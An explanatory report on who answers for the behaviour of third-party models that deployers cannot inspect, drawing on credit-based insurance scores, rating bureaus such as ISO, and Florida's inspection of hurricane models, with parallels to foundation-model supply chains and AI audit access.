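# Who answers for a third-party model's behavior when the deployer cannot inspect it: the insurance record and foundation models

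## What it means to use a model you cannot inspect

Companies often use a model built by another firm to make decisions about people. The deployer is the company that uses the model to make these decisions, and the vendor is the firm that supplies the model but does not make them. Vendors commonly keep the formula, code and data behind their models secret, so a deployer may have to answer to customers, courts and regulators for results it cannot trace. American insurers have worked this way for decades, using rates, hurricane loss estimates and credit-based scores from outside suppliers. Firms that build products on large AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google are now in a similar position.

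### One driver's quote

In December 2000 Ajene Edo phoned the American car insurer GEICO for a quote. GEICO looked up, among other things, his insurance score, a number computed by a model from credit records to predict a customer's insurance losses. GEICO had not built the model. Its *Brief for Petitioners*, filed when the dispute over Edo's quote reached the US Supreme Court, describes a 1998 contract with Trans Union, a credit bureau, and Fair Isaac, a pioneer of commercial scoring. The contract gave GEICO access to a "proprietary statistical insurance scoring system". For each applicant, GEICO received a score and up to four factors from the credit report that had most influenced the score. GEICO did not receive the report itself, and the brief mentions no right to see the formula.

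GEICO's computer turned the credit score into a weight, combined it with 14 other factors and placed Edo with GEICO Indemnity, the affiliate for moderate-risk drivers. A better score would have put him with GEICO General, which sold cheaper policies, so Edo paid more because of a formula that, as far as the brief shows, GEICO had never seen.

This was common. Fair Isaac, now called FICO, estimates that about 95 percent of car insurers use credit-based insurance scores where states allow them, according to *Credit-Based Insurance Scores*, a page from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' joint body.

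Besides the driver, three parties were involved. GEICO, the deployer, set the price. Fair Isaac and Trans Union were on the vendor side. The state insurance department, which reviews what insurers charge, was the regulator.

### Four ways to answer for a model

Answering for a model can mean explaining a decision, correcting it, paying for the harm or responding to the regulator. These duties can fall on different parties.

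GEICO was responsible for the explanation. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on credit records, requires a company that uses a credit report to notify the customer when it takes "adverse action" because of the report. In insurance, adverse action means a refusal, a cancellation, a higher charge or worse terms. But the only reasons GEICO could have given Edo were the factors the vendor's side had passed along.

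GEICO sent Edo no notice. Its system had also calculated where he would have been placed with a "neutral" score, one that ignored credit history, and the result was the same company at the same price. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), which FindLaw reproduces, the Supreme Court accepted that comparison and held that GEICO owed Edo nothing. The federal government had objected that some drivers deserve a better-than-neutral score, and that an error in the credit report could cost them money without their knowing. The Court conceded this but thought the alternative was worse, because insurers would have to notify nearly everyone and the notices would "go the way of junk mail". Edo's weight, 62 against a neutral 56, put him among the drivers the government was worried about, though nobody showed an error in his file.

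The credit bureau, which held the record, would have had to correct such an error first. The Federal Trade Commission's 2007 report to Congress, *Credit-Based Insurance Scores*, describes a model law, widely copied by the states, that requires an insurer to recalculate a customer's price once the bureau has corrected the credit report. If the formula itself was flawed, GEICO could have stopped using the score, but only the vendor could have repaired the formula.

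Edo sued GEICO companies but not Fair Isaac or Trans Union. He claimed no actual loss and asked for the damages the statute sets for willful violations, $100 to $1,000 for each member of a proposed nationwide class. GEICO estimated that the total could reach hundreds of millions of dollars. GEICO paid nothing because it had broken no rule. Safeco, another insurer in the same litigation, had sent no notices to new customers. The opinion on FindLaw leaves open whether that broke the law, but the Court found Safeco's reading of the statute reasonable enough that it was not reckless, so the drivers' claim for willful violation also failed.

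The insurer also answers to the regulator, and sometimes has to supply the vendor's documents. The Florida Senate's *Open Government Sunset Review of Section 626.97411, F.S., Credit Scoring Methodologies* (2007) explains that Florida's regulator wanted the formula behind any score an insurer used in its prices. An insurer that had bought its model might be able to quote prices without the formula, but it had to get the formula from the vendor before it could file. Alabama also requires insurers to file the scoring model, according to a state-by-state chart from the NAIC.

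### Four levels of access

How well a deployer can fulfill any of these duties depends on what it can see. The deepest access is to the model's internals, meaning its formula or code or, for an AI model, its weights (the learned numbers that determine its output). The deployer may also have documentation, the vendor's written account of how it built and tested the model. It may be able to submit inputs it chooses and study the outputs. It may also know the outcomes of its decisions, such as whether drivers with low scores later filed more claims.

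*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes several kinds of access to an AI system. "White-box" access is full access, including the weights and the freedom to train the system further. "Black-box" access lets a user design inputs, submit them and analyze the outputs. "Outside-the-box" access includes documentation, which can range from a short model card to complete records of training and testing. The boundaries are not settled, since that paper classes source code as outside-the-box access, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts it as part of white-box access.

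Insurers have long experience with outcomes, and score developers build on it. According to the FTC, developers take policies with known losses, go back to the credit information from the start of the period, and look for a model that would have predicted the losses. An insurer that has its own customers' scores and claims can run a rougher version without the formula by sorting customers by score and checking whether claims fall as scores rise. The insurer would learn whether the scores predict claims across its customers, but not why, or whether Edo's score was right.

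As GEICO described the arrangement, it saw the model's output for each applicant but not the credit report that went in. It therefore could not change one entry and see how the score changed, which even black-box access is assumed to allow. Deployers can usually see outcomes, often have some control over inputs, get whatever documentation the vendor provides, and rarely see the internals. Employers that buy AI hiring tools are in a similar position. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) lists the choice of vendor among their powers and notes that they cannot inspect the vendor's algorithm.

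Opinions differ on how much a reviewer can learn from outputs alone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as the minimum for an audit. Such access yields concrete evidence about the particular system, works whatever is inside, and lets an auditor repeat a query as often as needed, which is hard to do with a human recruiter suspected of bias. The paper calls the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behavior in practice. That seems too strong, since a test covers only the inputs somebody tried, on the version that was running that day. The other paper argues in its title that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, which is compatible with treating it as the minimum.

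### What the law asks of an insurance price

States do most of the regulating of insurance in the United States. An insurer submits a rate filing, meaning its prices, rules and supporting evidence, to the regulator of each state where it sells. When it may start charging the new price varies. GAO's *Homeowners Insurance* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, gives the count for 2018 to 2022:

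| System | What the insurer must do | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Wait for the regulator's approval | 15 states |
| File-and-use | File first; the regulator has a fixed time to object | 23 states and the District of Columbia |
| Use-and-file | Charge the new price at once and file at the same time | 10 states |

Alaska and Wyoming fit none of the three categories. The differences matter less than they seem to, because even in file-and-use states insurers rarely apply a new rate before the regulator approves it, since refunding customers later would be too difficult.

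The legal test for insurance rates is much the same everywhere. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 48.19.020 Rate standard* provides, in wording that dates from 1947, that premium rates "shall not be excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory". The Texas Legislature's *Insurance Code* defines these terms. A rate is excessive if it is likely to produce an unreasonably high long-term profit for the coverage provided. It is inadequate if it cannot cover projected losses and expenses, and keeping it would endanger the insurer's solvency or seriously harm competition. It is unfairly discriminatory if it lacks a sound actuarial basis, bears no reasonable relationship to expected losses and expenses, or is based even partly on race, creed or color.

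Insurers may thus charge people different prices without being "unfairly discriminatory," as long as the differences track expected costs. One state regulator told the GAO that it had rejected a plan to price renter's insurance by the tenant's criminal history because it did not believe that history was related to property risks such as wind damage. Florida's regulator sought a broader standard. It read the state's 2003 law on credit information as a ban on scores that disproportionately burden some racial or income groups, while insurers held to the actuarial meaning. According to Florida Senate staff, an administrative law judge agreed with the regulator's reading but struck down its rule in 2006, mainly because the rule gave insurers too little guidance on what counted as a disparate impact.

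Outright refusals can be rare. According to the Texas Department of Insurance's *Property and Casualty Rate Reviews*, the department reviewed 2,078 filings in 2025 and disapproved none. Insurers withdrew 126, and the department rejected 81 on technical grounds. It asked for more information on 81 percent of filings, so it scrutinizes them mostly by asking questions, which the insurer has to answer even when a vendor has the information.

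The state applies its test to the insurer's rate. A firm that sells scores charges no premiums, so its model is subject to that test mainly through the filings of insurers that use it. The major historical exception is the rating bureau, which pools insurers' claims data and once produced the rates themselves.

### Why vendors keep models closed

The usual legal ground for refusing inspection is trade secrecy. Under Florida's definition, which the Florida Senate staff quote, information such as a formula must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it, and its owner must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A vendor that gave its formula to every customer without requiring them to keep it confidential would risk losing its claim to trade secrecy.

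The secrecy has a commercial motive. Scores are expensive to develop and require a great deal of claims data, and insurers told the FTC that predicting risk is an important way in which they compete. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* observes that the more access an auditor has, the closer the auditor comes to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. One possible compromise is what *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* calls "de facto white-box" access, in which an outsider can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its parameters.

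A company can disclose a model to the state without revealing it to competitors. Florida required insurers to file the formula and made it confidential once filed. Its legislature reasoned that without confidentiality, insurers would withhold information the regulator needed. Insurers told the Florida staff that in states where these filings are public, they use either a vendor's public model or a simpler model of their own that they consider less accurate.

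The vendor ChoicePoint did publish its models. According to industry estimates the FTC collected, about two-thirds of the insurers that relied on an outside score used ChoicePoint's. That does not prove that openness helped sales, but it counts against the claim that a scoring business cannot survive without secrecy.

### From scores to foundation models

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model that many organizations adapt or call over the internet for their own uses. Its vendor is usually called the developer. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI and Mistral among the suppliers. A deployer commonly reaches the model through an application programming interface, or API. Its software sends a request to computers that the developer runs or controls, and the model's result comes back. The model's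 weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, stay on those computers. Some developers publish their weights, and a deployer can then run the model on its own machines, but it cannot read the weights as it would a scoring formula, and the training data often stays closed.

Suppose an insurer has such a model read repair estimates and recommend what to pay. The insurer is better placed than GEICO was to run tests, because it can write any estimate and see what the model recommends. But the model's output is harder to check than a score, which is a single number with a single purpose that insurers can eventually compare with claims. A foundation model produces free text on almost any subject, and often no later event settles whether the text was right.

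More firms also contribute to the result. Cen and colleagues started from 36 model providers and found about 9,700 organizations linked to one another in public documents. They warn that responsibility and liability fragment when many organizations jointly produce and deploy a system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the company a regulator holds responsible may not know of a risk: suppliers withhold what they know, probably for commercial confidentiality; a supplier may not realize it has created a risk; or the risk may arise only when several firms' technologies interact. The paper would keep the user primarily responsible but calls it "doctrinally incoherent" to assign all responsibility to a single member of the chain. American rate law came close to assigning all of it to the insurer, so its record is useful evidence on whether that arrangement can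 work.

Three questions recur in that record. The first is how much a deployer must validate a model it cannot look inside, where validating means checking that the model is sound and fit for the deployer's use. The second is what the contract gives the deployer, which may be documents, test results or an indemnity (a promise to cover its losses from specified claims), or may be very little. The third is who can make the vendor open the model to regulators, and whether the demand must go through the deployer or can go directly to the vendor.

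## Rating bureaus and the return of the final price to insurers, 1945 to 1997

For much of the twentieth century, American insurers could get a finished price from a rating bureau, which projected the cost of future claims from its pooled data and usually added allowances for expenses and profit. By the 1990s, insurers in most of the country were again responsible for the finished price, but bureaus still made most of the projections of future claims.

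### Why insurers pooled their claims

An insurer learns what a policy cost it months or years after selling it, whereas a manufacturer knows most of its costs when it sets a price. The insurer therefore has to predict the cost from a large number of past claims. Thompson (2006), in *Testimony of Mr. Kevin Thompson*, explained this problem to a US Senate committee on behalf of the Insurance Services Office (ISO), the leading bureau for property and liability insurance. Commercial general liability insurance, which covers businesses against injury and damage claims by others, has more than 1,100 classes, from hardware stores to coal mines. Few insurers have enough customers in each class and state to tell whether high claims reflect a risky class or bad luck.

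Regulators took the same view. The Minnesota Department of Commerce's *Statement of Need and Reasonableness* (1982) concluded that, with over 600 occupational classes to price, no insurer could produce a sound set of class rates for workers' compensation, which pays for injuries at work, from its own data. More than 100 companies sold this insurance in the state. None had more than 10 percent of the market, and two-thirds had less than half a percent.

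Actuaries express how far they trust a small body of data as a credibility weight between 0 and 1. Eisenach (1985), in *The Role of Collective Pricing in Auto Insurance*, a staff study for the Federal Trade Commission, reproduces the scale ISO used for car insurance territories in Illinois. A territory with 3,000 claims got full weight. The steps below that fit a square-root rule, in which a territory with n claims has the weight Z = √(n/3,000), and the estimate is:

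Z × (the territory's own experience) + (1 − Z) × (the state's experience)

A territory with 750 claims thus has a weight of one half. If its claims averaged $240 per car and the state's averaged $200, the estimate would be $220. Eisenach estimated that 3,000 claims required data on roughly 60,000 policies, since about one driver in twenty had an accident each year. When ISO revised its figures in 1982, even its pooled data reached full credibility in only three of 26 Illinois territories.

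Pooling was also cheap. Thompson gave the example of an insurer that collects $50 million a year in general liability premiums across 25 states and paid ISO about $75,000 a year, or 0.15 percent of premium, for that line's cost projections, rules and policy wording. The same material cost ISO more than $11 million to produce in 2005. At the industry's best profit margin between 2000 and 2004, 9.1 percent of premium, the insurer would have earned about $4.6 million, so repeating ISO's work would have cost more than its entire profit.

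Thompson was arguing to keep the industry's antitrust exemption, and the comparison assumes that without ISO each insurer would have to do everything itself. Eisenach considered each task separately. Pooling data and defining risk classes seemed to justify a jointly owned organization, partly because an independent supplier could raise its price once insurers had built their systems around its format. But consultants could project future claims just as well, and turning those projections into a price took only simple arithmetic.

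### The bargain of 1945

Competitors that set prices together normally break antitrust law. Insurers had long set prices together with the states' support, and state governments often required them to join rating bureaus and charge the bureaus' rates. In 1944 the Supreme Court put this practice in doubt when it held in *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* that insurance was interstate commerce and therefore subject to the federal antitrust statutes.

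Congress responded in March 1945 with the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which exempts the "business of insurance" from federal antitrust law to the extent that state law regulates it. Boycotts, coercion and intimidation remain illegal. A state that wanted its insurers to keep the exemption had to regulate them, so the National Association of Insurance Commissioners drafted a model law that let bureaus make rates jointly and required the state to approve every rate before use. Most states had adopted its main features by 1955. California also authorized joint ratemaking but let insurers charge new rates without filing them.

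Under the model law, the bureau's rate became the standard. An insurer that wanted to charge a different rate had to ask the state for a "deviation", and the bureau could oppose the request. Bureaus could also require their members to charge bureau rates. Thompson called ISO's predecessors cartels and recalled the "stamping offices" they ran to enforce their rates, rules and policy forms.

That control weakened over the next 25 years. Court decisions made it harder for bureaus to contest other companies' filings, and from 1967 more states let insurers use a new car insurance rate without waiting for approval. ISO, formed in 1971 from six bureaus and service organizations, called its prices "advisory rates" and left insurers free to depart from them. Its bylaws barred it from opposing an insurer that did. The National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI) had the equivalent role in workers'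 compensation.

In return, the states licensed the bureaus, examined them and reviewed their filings. A licensed bureau could file rates for its members, so one filing could meet the legal duty of hundreds of insurers. This arrangement also let the regulator question the maker of the model directly, whereas with credit scores Florida had to get the formula through the insurers that used it. Recent proposals to register the vendors of insurers' models would partly restore that power.

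### What an examination of ISO covered

New York law requires the state to examine organizations such as Insurance Services Office (ISO) at least once every five years. *Report on Examination of Insurance Services Office, Inc* (Mohamed, 2007) covers 2000 to 2004. The previous New York examination had looked at ISO as it stood at the end of 1993, so the interval was eleven years.

Mohamed was a senior examiner at the New York Insurance Department, which also hired a consulting actuary for the examination. Most of the work concerned data. The reviewers studied how ISO screened insurers' submissions for errors, whether the totals matched the insurers' annual financial statements, and how ISO handled discrepancies. They also reviewed the controls on data that ISO used to compare classes and territories. At three insurers, examiners traced samples of policies and claims from the original paperwork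 through the insurer's computer records to the figures sent to ISO. The examination also covered ISO's management, licenses, fees and computer systems.

The reviewers found the data good enough for actuarial work. Their recommendations concerned computing: who could authorize program changes, who could enter the tape library, how long passwords should be, and how ISO would keep running after a disaster. New York's examiners had recommended in 1981, and again in the report before Mohamed's, that ISO make random checks of data at insurers' offices. ISO answered that the checks would cost too much and bring very little benefit. After the visits to the three insurers, Mohamed agreed for the department that the checks seemed unnecessary.

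Mohamed's report does not describe any comparison of ISO's past projections with the claims that followed. The department reviewed ISO's projections separately, when ISO filed them, and could raise questions then. The periodic examination was closer to an audit of the data and the organization than to a validation of the model.

ISO operated in every state, and states could read one another's examination reports, which saved small insurance departments a good deal of work. The Maine State Legislature's *Report of the Subcommittee to Study the Laws Regulating Antitrust Activities* (1988) found that Maine's regulator read other states' reports on the bureaus but did not follow up on the faults they identified. It recommended that the regulator start doing so and judge for itself whether the other state's review was adequate.

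### How much insurers relied on the bureau

The Maine study, prompted by a bill to ban the use of rating organizations in ratemaking, counted the insurers that relied on them. About 380 companies were licensed to sell property and casualty insurance in the state, and about 300 of them had authorized ISO to file rates, rules or policy forms for them in at least one line of insurance.

Insurers' reliance on ISO filings varied greatly by line. In Maine, the ten largest general liability insurers all used them, as did the ten largest sellers of package policies for businesses. Four of the top ten homeowners insurers filed their own rates, as did nine of the top ten private car liability insurers. This fits the statistical argument for pooling, because car insurance has far more policies and claims to learn from than coal mine liability insurance.

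ISO's filing authority did not oblige an insurer to charge ISO's price. Maine's regulator received almost 3,000 filings in 1987, and 1,896 of them were deviations from bureau rates and rules, mostly ISO's. Most of the ISO deviations concerned rules, so the count is weaker evidence of independent pricing than it seems. The regulator estimated that insurers departing from ISO's rates went lower nearly 90 percent of the time. In workers' compensation, no insurer departed from the maximum rates, which the state set after NCCI had filed on the industry's behalf. The regulator attributed this to a long dispute over whether those rates were high enough.

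Some of the independent insurers still relied on ISO. The subcommittee surveyed eleven of them, and seven answered. State Farm set its rates from its own policyholders' experience. Canal, which insured commercial vehicles, said that ISO's rates did not suit its customers. Peerless filed its own car insurance rates but said it depended absolutely on the existence of ISO's program, which it used to supplement its own data where they were thin.

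### The argument over shared prices

Jay Angoff, counsel for the National Insurance Consumer Organization, told the Maine subcommittee that bureau rates made insurance more expensive. He said that ISO projected claims high enough for the least efficient insurer to make a profit, then added more for expenses than most companies spent. Insurers set their prices close to ISO's, and having a ready-made price gave them less reason to watch their own costs. Because they all relied on ISO's judgment, any mistake in it affected the whole industry. Angoff blamed this for the extreme swings in insurance prices from year to year.

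Angoff would have let insurers keep pooling data. Small companies would still have access to past claims and could hire an actuary for a few hours or buy software to do the rest. The main example was Michigan, where, according to Angoff, workers' compensation rates fell by 30.6 percent after the state ended the antitrust exemption for that line and insurers had to work out their own inflation adjustments, expenses and profit. In the Maine State Legislature's summary of the testimony, Angoff does not account for anything else that changed in Michigan at the time.

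A group of five Maine insurers replied that they examined each filing ISO made for them, rather than following it blindly, and decided whether to accept, delay or reject it, or file a deviation. They had a strong reason to avoid high prices, since the safest customers would leave for a competitor and the riskier ones would stay. If ISO could no longer file rates, they would need more actuaries, and the state would have to review more than 300 filings instead of one. The subcommittee saw a tension in the industry's case, because insurers praised the single filing for saving money but also cited the many deviations from it as proof of competition.

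Economists had also been arguing over whether a rating bureau is a cartel that keeps prices up or a service that does certain jobs more cheaply for everyone. Danzon (1983) set out both accounts in *Rating Bureaus in U.S. Property Liability Insurance Markets*. An insurers' trade group paid for part of the research, which leaned toward the service account. The paper cites figures from earlier work on New York, which stopped requiring prior approval in January 1970. Among the 30 largest insurers, the share of homeowners premiums charged at something other than bureau rates rose from 24.7 percent in 1969 to 78.9 percent in 1972. For car liability insurance, it rose from 38.3 to 50.6 percent. These increases suggest that insurers had kept to bureau rates largely because the need for state approval made it harder to leave them.

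Eisenach's larger study for the FTC first measured how closely insurers followed ISO's rates. It compared 7,295 car insurance prices from ISO's own surveys in 40 states in 1980 with the ISO rate for the same policy and territory. Only 4.0 percent were identical, and more than half were over 10 percent below the ISO rate. Exact matches made up 5.3 percent of prices in states that required prior approval and 0.3 percent in states that did not.

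The second step was to ask whether prices were higher where joint ratemaking was stronger. Eisenach compared average premiums per car across the states, using regression to allow for accident injuries, car theft, population density and other influences on cost. Joint ratemaking entered the analysis in three ways:

- whether ISO published finished rates in the state or only projected claims costs;
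- whether a committee of insurers reviewed ISO's figures;
- how concentrated the market would be if all the companies that received ISO rates acted as one firm.

Eisenach found no statistically significant effect on prices by any of these measures. There was also little sign that joint ratemaking produced savings beyond those from pooling data.

Eisenach called the measures fairly crude and claimed "only to have looked hard" and found no evidence of collusion. The results weaken the charge that ISO ran an effective cartel in car insurance. They are much weaker evidence about general liability, where in Maine every leading insurer used ISO's filings. They also don't refute Angoff's point about shared mistakes, because a bureau can err too high one year and too low the next without raising the average price.

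Eisenach's account of ISO's methods shows how such a mistake could spread. In the 1982 Illinois revision, ISO's formula showed claims costs rising by 1.3 percent for injuries and 4.8 percent for property damage. ISO used 8 and 9 percent instead, explaining that its figures might otherwise prove inadequate in a time of inflation. Applied once, the change raises the projected cost of injury claims by about 6.6 percent (1.08 divided by 1.013). ISO may have been right about inflation, but every insurer that adopted the projection also adopted ISO's judgment. In virtually every ISO filing Eisenach examined, ISO had replaced a calculated factor with one based on judgment.

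### From advisory rates to loss costs

ISO already had a way of supplying only part of the price. Illinois let its rating law lapse in August 1971, and for about a year insurers there apparently had no antitrust exemption. ISO therefore developed a procedure for Illinois in which it published only the loss cost, meaning the expected cost of claims per unit insured, including the cost of settling them. Insurers added their other expenses and profit. By the mid-1980s ISO used this procedure for car insurance in 26 states.

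In April 1989 ISO announced that it would stop issuing advisory rates. *Turning a Bureau into a Business*, by Crifo and Fusco, two ISO officers, describes the pressure it was under. Several state attorneys general had brought a federal antitrust suit in March 1988 against ISO and a number of insurers and reinsurers. The suit concerned the drafting of policy wording rather than prices, but the McCarran-Ferguson exemption had been under attack for years, and ISO was an organization of competitors. The changeover began in 1990, and ISO aimed to complete it for every line and state by the end of 1993. NCCI and the Surety Association began the same change.

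The insurer's part of the calculation is short. Suppose ISO publishes a loss cost of $200 for a year's cover, and an insurer needs 35 percent of its premium for expenses and profit. The other 65 percent has to pay for claims, so the premium is:

$200 / 0.65 = $307.69

Adding 35 percent to $200 would give only $270, which is too little, because the 35 percent is a share of the premium and not of the loss cost. Now suppose that the insurer's own records lead it to expect claims 5 percent below average. It starts from $190 and charges:

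$190 / 0.65 = $292.31

An insurer with average claims but lower overheads, needing only 30 percent, would charge $285.71. Two insurers can start from the same loss cost and charge different prices, and each can explain its price to a regulator.

Insurers can also end up at the old price. ISO's advisory rates in the filings Eisenach saw had always allowed 20 percent of premium for selling costs, 8.5 percent for general expenses and 5 percent for profit, or 33.5 percent in all. Any insurer that knew this could divide the loss cost by 0.665 and recover the rate ISO no longer published, in this case $300.75. The reform made insurers responsible for the final price but could not ensure that they worked it out independently.

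ISO still made two of the hardest judgments, loss development and trend. Loss development is an estimate of how much more insurers will pay for accidents that have already happened. If a period's claims have usually ended up 1.2 times their 15-month figure, the actuary multiplies that figure by 1.2. Trend then adjusts the result for expected changes in how often people claim and how much each claim costs, up to the period the new policy will cover. A mistake in either carries through to the price. With the 35 percent allowance above, a loss cost that is $10 too high adds $15.38 to the premium.

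Minnesota had planned a more thorough division for workers' compensation, to take full effect in 1986. A "data service organization" would pool the claims and make only part of the adjustment for loss development. Insurers would decide the rest of that adjustment and all of the adjustment for trend. The Minnesota Department of Commerce reasoned that every insurer needed the pooled claims history, but that people could legitimately disagree about how well it predicted the future.

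| Judgment | ISO advisory rates | ISO loss costs after the reform | Minnesota's plan for workers' compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling and checking claims data | Bureau | Bureau | Data service organization |
| Loss development | Bureau | Bureau | Divided between the two |
| Trend | Bureau | Bureau | Insurer |
| Expenses and profit | Bureau | Insurer | Insurer |
| Final rate | Bureau's rate, unless the insurer deviated | Insurer | Insurer |

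Insurers were free to change ISO's trend. ISO distributed the detailed statistics behind its loss costs and, according to Thompson, encouraged insurers to apply their own experience and actuarial judgment. GEICO had no comparable data for the credit score it bought from Fair Isaac and Trans Union. Even with ISO's statistics, however, some insurers may have been unable to make their own changes. Minnesota's regulator had observed that many companies could not set rates on their own because they had always left that work to the bureau. ISO offered to build software to help insurers account for investment income, another task it had previously done for them, but found too little interest to go ahead.

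### Who controlled the bureau

Not every state gave up bureau-made prices. When Crifo and Fusco wrote, New Jersey and Puerto Rico had not yet adopted a workable loss-cost procedure. North Carolina had gone furthest in keeping bureau-made prices. *Regulating Rates*, by Finger and George, described its system in 1985. Every company that sold private car, home or workers' compensation insurance had to belong to the North Carolina Rate Bureau, which filed a complete set of rates for the whole industry. A committee of twelve insurers approved the filing before it went to the state's insurance commissioner, and an insurer that wanted to charge less had to ask the commissioner for a deviation.

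Elsewhere ISO was moving away from insurer control. Committees of insurers had made all the decisions about its products, including the methods behind the rates, until the 1989 reforms gave those decisions to ISO's staff. Insurers' actuaries still reviewed the methods, but only as advisers. By 1994 insurers had also given up control of the organization to a board with seven directors from outside the industry. In 1997 ISO became an independent for-profit company. Insurers could own shares, but they elected only three of its eleven directors.

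ISO was now an ordinary vendor that sold standard policy wording (more recently including exclusions for AI) as well as loss costs. The change addressed the complaint that competitors were setting prices together. It also made insurers fully responsible for the final price in the same years that they lost their say over the projection behind it. An insurer that thought ISO's trend was too high could no longer vote against it in committee, but it could adjust the figure in its own filing and defend the adjustment to the regulator, or do without ISO's loss costs.

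## Hurricane models and Florida's inspection commission, from 1995

Insurers could learn a good deal from pooled claims about car accidents, which happen every day, but little about hurricanes. After Hurricane Andrew struck south Florida in August 1992, insurers increasingly relied on computer models from outside firms. In 1995 Florida created a commission of experts to inspect those models before insurers could use them to justify their prices. No other state had such a body in 2011, according to Insurance Journal's *Florida Braces as RMS Model Makes Landfall* (2011).

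### Why past claims were a poor guide

Suppose a storm has a 1 percent chance of striking each year and would cost an insurer $100 million. The expected cost is $1 million a year. The chance that 30 years of records contain no such storm is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 percent, and the average annual cost in those records would be zero. If the storm struck once, the average would be about $3.3 million, which is also far from the expected cost. Pooling claims with other insurers in the area does not help much, because their claims come from the same few storms.

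Past claims also reflected only the houses that stood at the time, and Florida had grown quickly. The Louisiana Property and Casualty Insurance Commission's *Full Commission Meeting Minutes* (2011) record a discussion of the history between the modeling firm Risk Management Solutions (RMS) and Louisiana officials. Neither RMS nor its main competitor was widely known before Andrew. That storm, and to some extent Hugo in 1989, sped up the models' development because the historical record had proved inadequate for making estimates.

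### How a catastrophe model works

A catastrophe model replaces the short record of real storms with a long list of simulated ones. RMS described four components:

1. The event component generates possible hurricanes, each with a path, a strength and an annual probability.
2. The hazard component calculates the peak wind at each insured address, allowing for the way a storm weakens over land and for the friction of the surface.
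3. The vulnerability component contains damage functions, which convert wind speed into the share of a building's value that the storm would destroy. The share depends on features such as construction, age and roof type.
4. The financial component applies deductibles, policy limits and reinsurance (the insurance that insurers buy for themselves).

If the damage function gives 10 percent for a house insured for $300,000, the damage is $30,000. With a $6,000 deductible, the insured loss is $24,000. The model repeats this calculation for every house and every storm.

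RMS showed the Louisiana officials a simplified list for one insurer. The last column below multiplies each storm's probability by its loss.

| Storm | Annual probability | Loss ($ million) | Chance of a loss at least this large in a year | Share of average annual loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 100 | 0.01% | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 50 | 0.51% | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 40 | 0.81% | 0.120 |
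| 4 | 0.65% | 25 | 1.45% | 0.163 |
| 5 | 0.9% | 20 | 2.34% | 0.180 |
| 6 | 1.0% | 15 | 3.32% | 0.150 |
| 7 | 1.5% | 12 | 4.77% | 0.180 |

These seven storms add about $1.05 million to the average annual loss, which is the hurricane counterpart of ISO's loss cost and goes into the premium. The fourth column shows that a loss of $40 million or more has a 0.81 percent chance of occurring each year, or roughly once in 124 years. Insurers call the loss at a chosen level of rarity the "probable maximum loss" and use it to decide how much capital and reinsurance they need.

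### Who built the models

Karen Clark was a pioneer of catastrophe modeling. Her firm, AIR, started around 1988, as did RMS, which began at Stanford University and focused initially on earthquakes. EQECAT was the third large vendor. AIR Worldwide (2011) reported that 20 of the 25 largest home insurers in Florida used its hurricane model by April 2011.

RMS's customers licensed the software and ran it on their own computers. They entered data on the buildings they insured and chose among many settings, so they could test the model far more freely than GEICO could test a credit score. But the model's workings were trade secrets, and few insurers had the staff to judge them anyway. RMS had more than 500 employees in 2011, about 100 of them with doctorates, and had spent over $150 million on research and development in 12 years.

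Outcomes were also little help in checking the models. An insurer can compare credit scores with claims after a few years, but it would need many centuries of storms to check an estimate of the once-in-a-century loss. Comparing different vendors' models helps only a little. When a Louisiana official asked how two models could agree about a company while the third gave a very different result, RMS replied that models use different assumptions and that there is no one right answer.

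### How Florida inspects a model

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology deals directly with the vendor. Its 12 members include the state's insurance consumer advocate, an actuary from the insurance regulator, the head of the state-backed insurer Citizens, an actuary from a private insurer and several university experts. The procedure below comes from the commission's current manual, the *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025).

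1. The commission revises its standards every odd-numbered year. The 2025 set has 38, in six groups: general, meteorological, statistical, vulnerability, actuarial and computing.
2. The vendor submits a document explaining how its model meets each standard, with completed tables, maps and signed certifications from its experts. If the model passes, the commission posts the final version online.
3. The commission lists "deficiencies", meaning missing or unclear documentation, and sets a deadline for correcting them. It also lists questions about how the model works.
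4. A "professional team" visits the vendor. It includes specialists in meteorology, structural engineering, actuarial science, statistics and computer science. They examine data and code and watch the model run under their supervision, so that the vendor cannot retune it just to get the results it wants.
5. The vendor explains its trade secrets to the commission in a closed session.
6. The commission votes in public. A model that fails one standard fails the whole review, though the vendor can appeal within 30 days.
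7. Acceptance expires. For models that pass under the 2025 standards, it will end on November 1, 2029.

The team checks whether the model meets the standards but does not give an opinion on whether the model is appropriate. The team may react to a correction the vendor proposes, but it may not tell the vendor how to fix a problem. The vendor therefore remains responsible for the model's correctness.

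The 2025 standards added a requirement that vendors document their policy on AI and each use of it in building the model, including how they trained the AI and measured its effectiveness. A separate new standard covers the use of AI in software engineering. The first on-site reviews under these rules are due between January and April 2027.

When the commission published the manual, five of its 12 seats were vacant, including those for experts in meteorology, statistics and computer system design. Seven members make a quorum, so every remaining member had to take part for the commission to vote. The professional team still had specialists in all the required fields, but its members cannot vote.

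### What the reviewers asked in 2025

Five specialists spent four days in April 2025 with 19 people from Impact Forecasting, the modeling arm of the insurance broker Aon, and its affiliates. They were working under the 2023 standards of the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology. The commission's *Professional Team Report* (2025) on the visit shows that the new version of the firm's hurricane model raised Florida's estimated average annual losses by 20.1 percent before deductibles. Changes to the hazard component accounted for 12.7 percent and changes to vulnerability for 6.3 percent.

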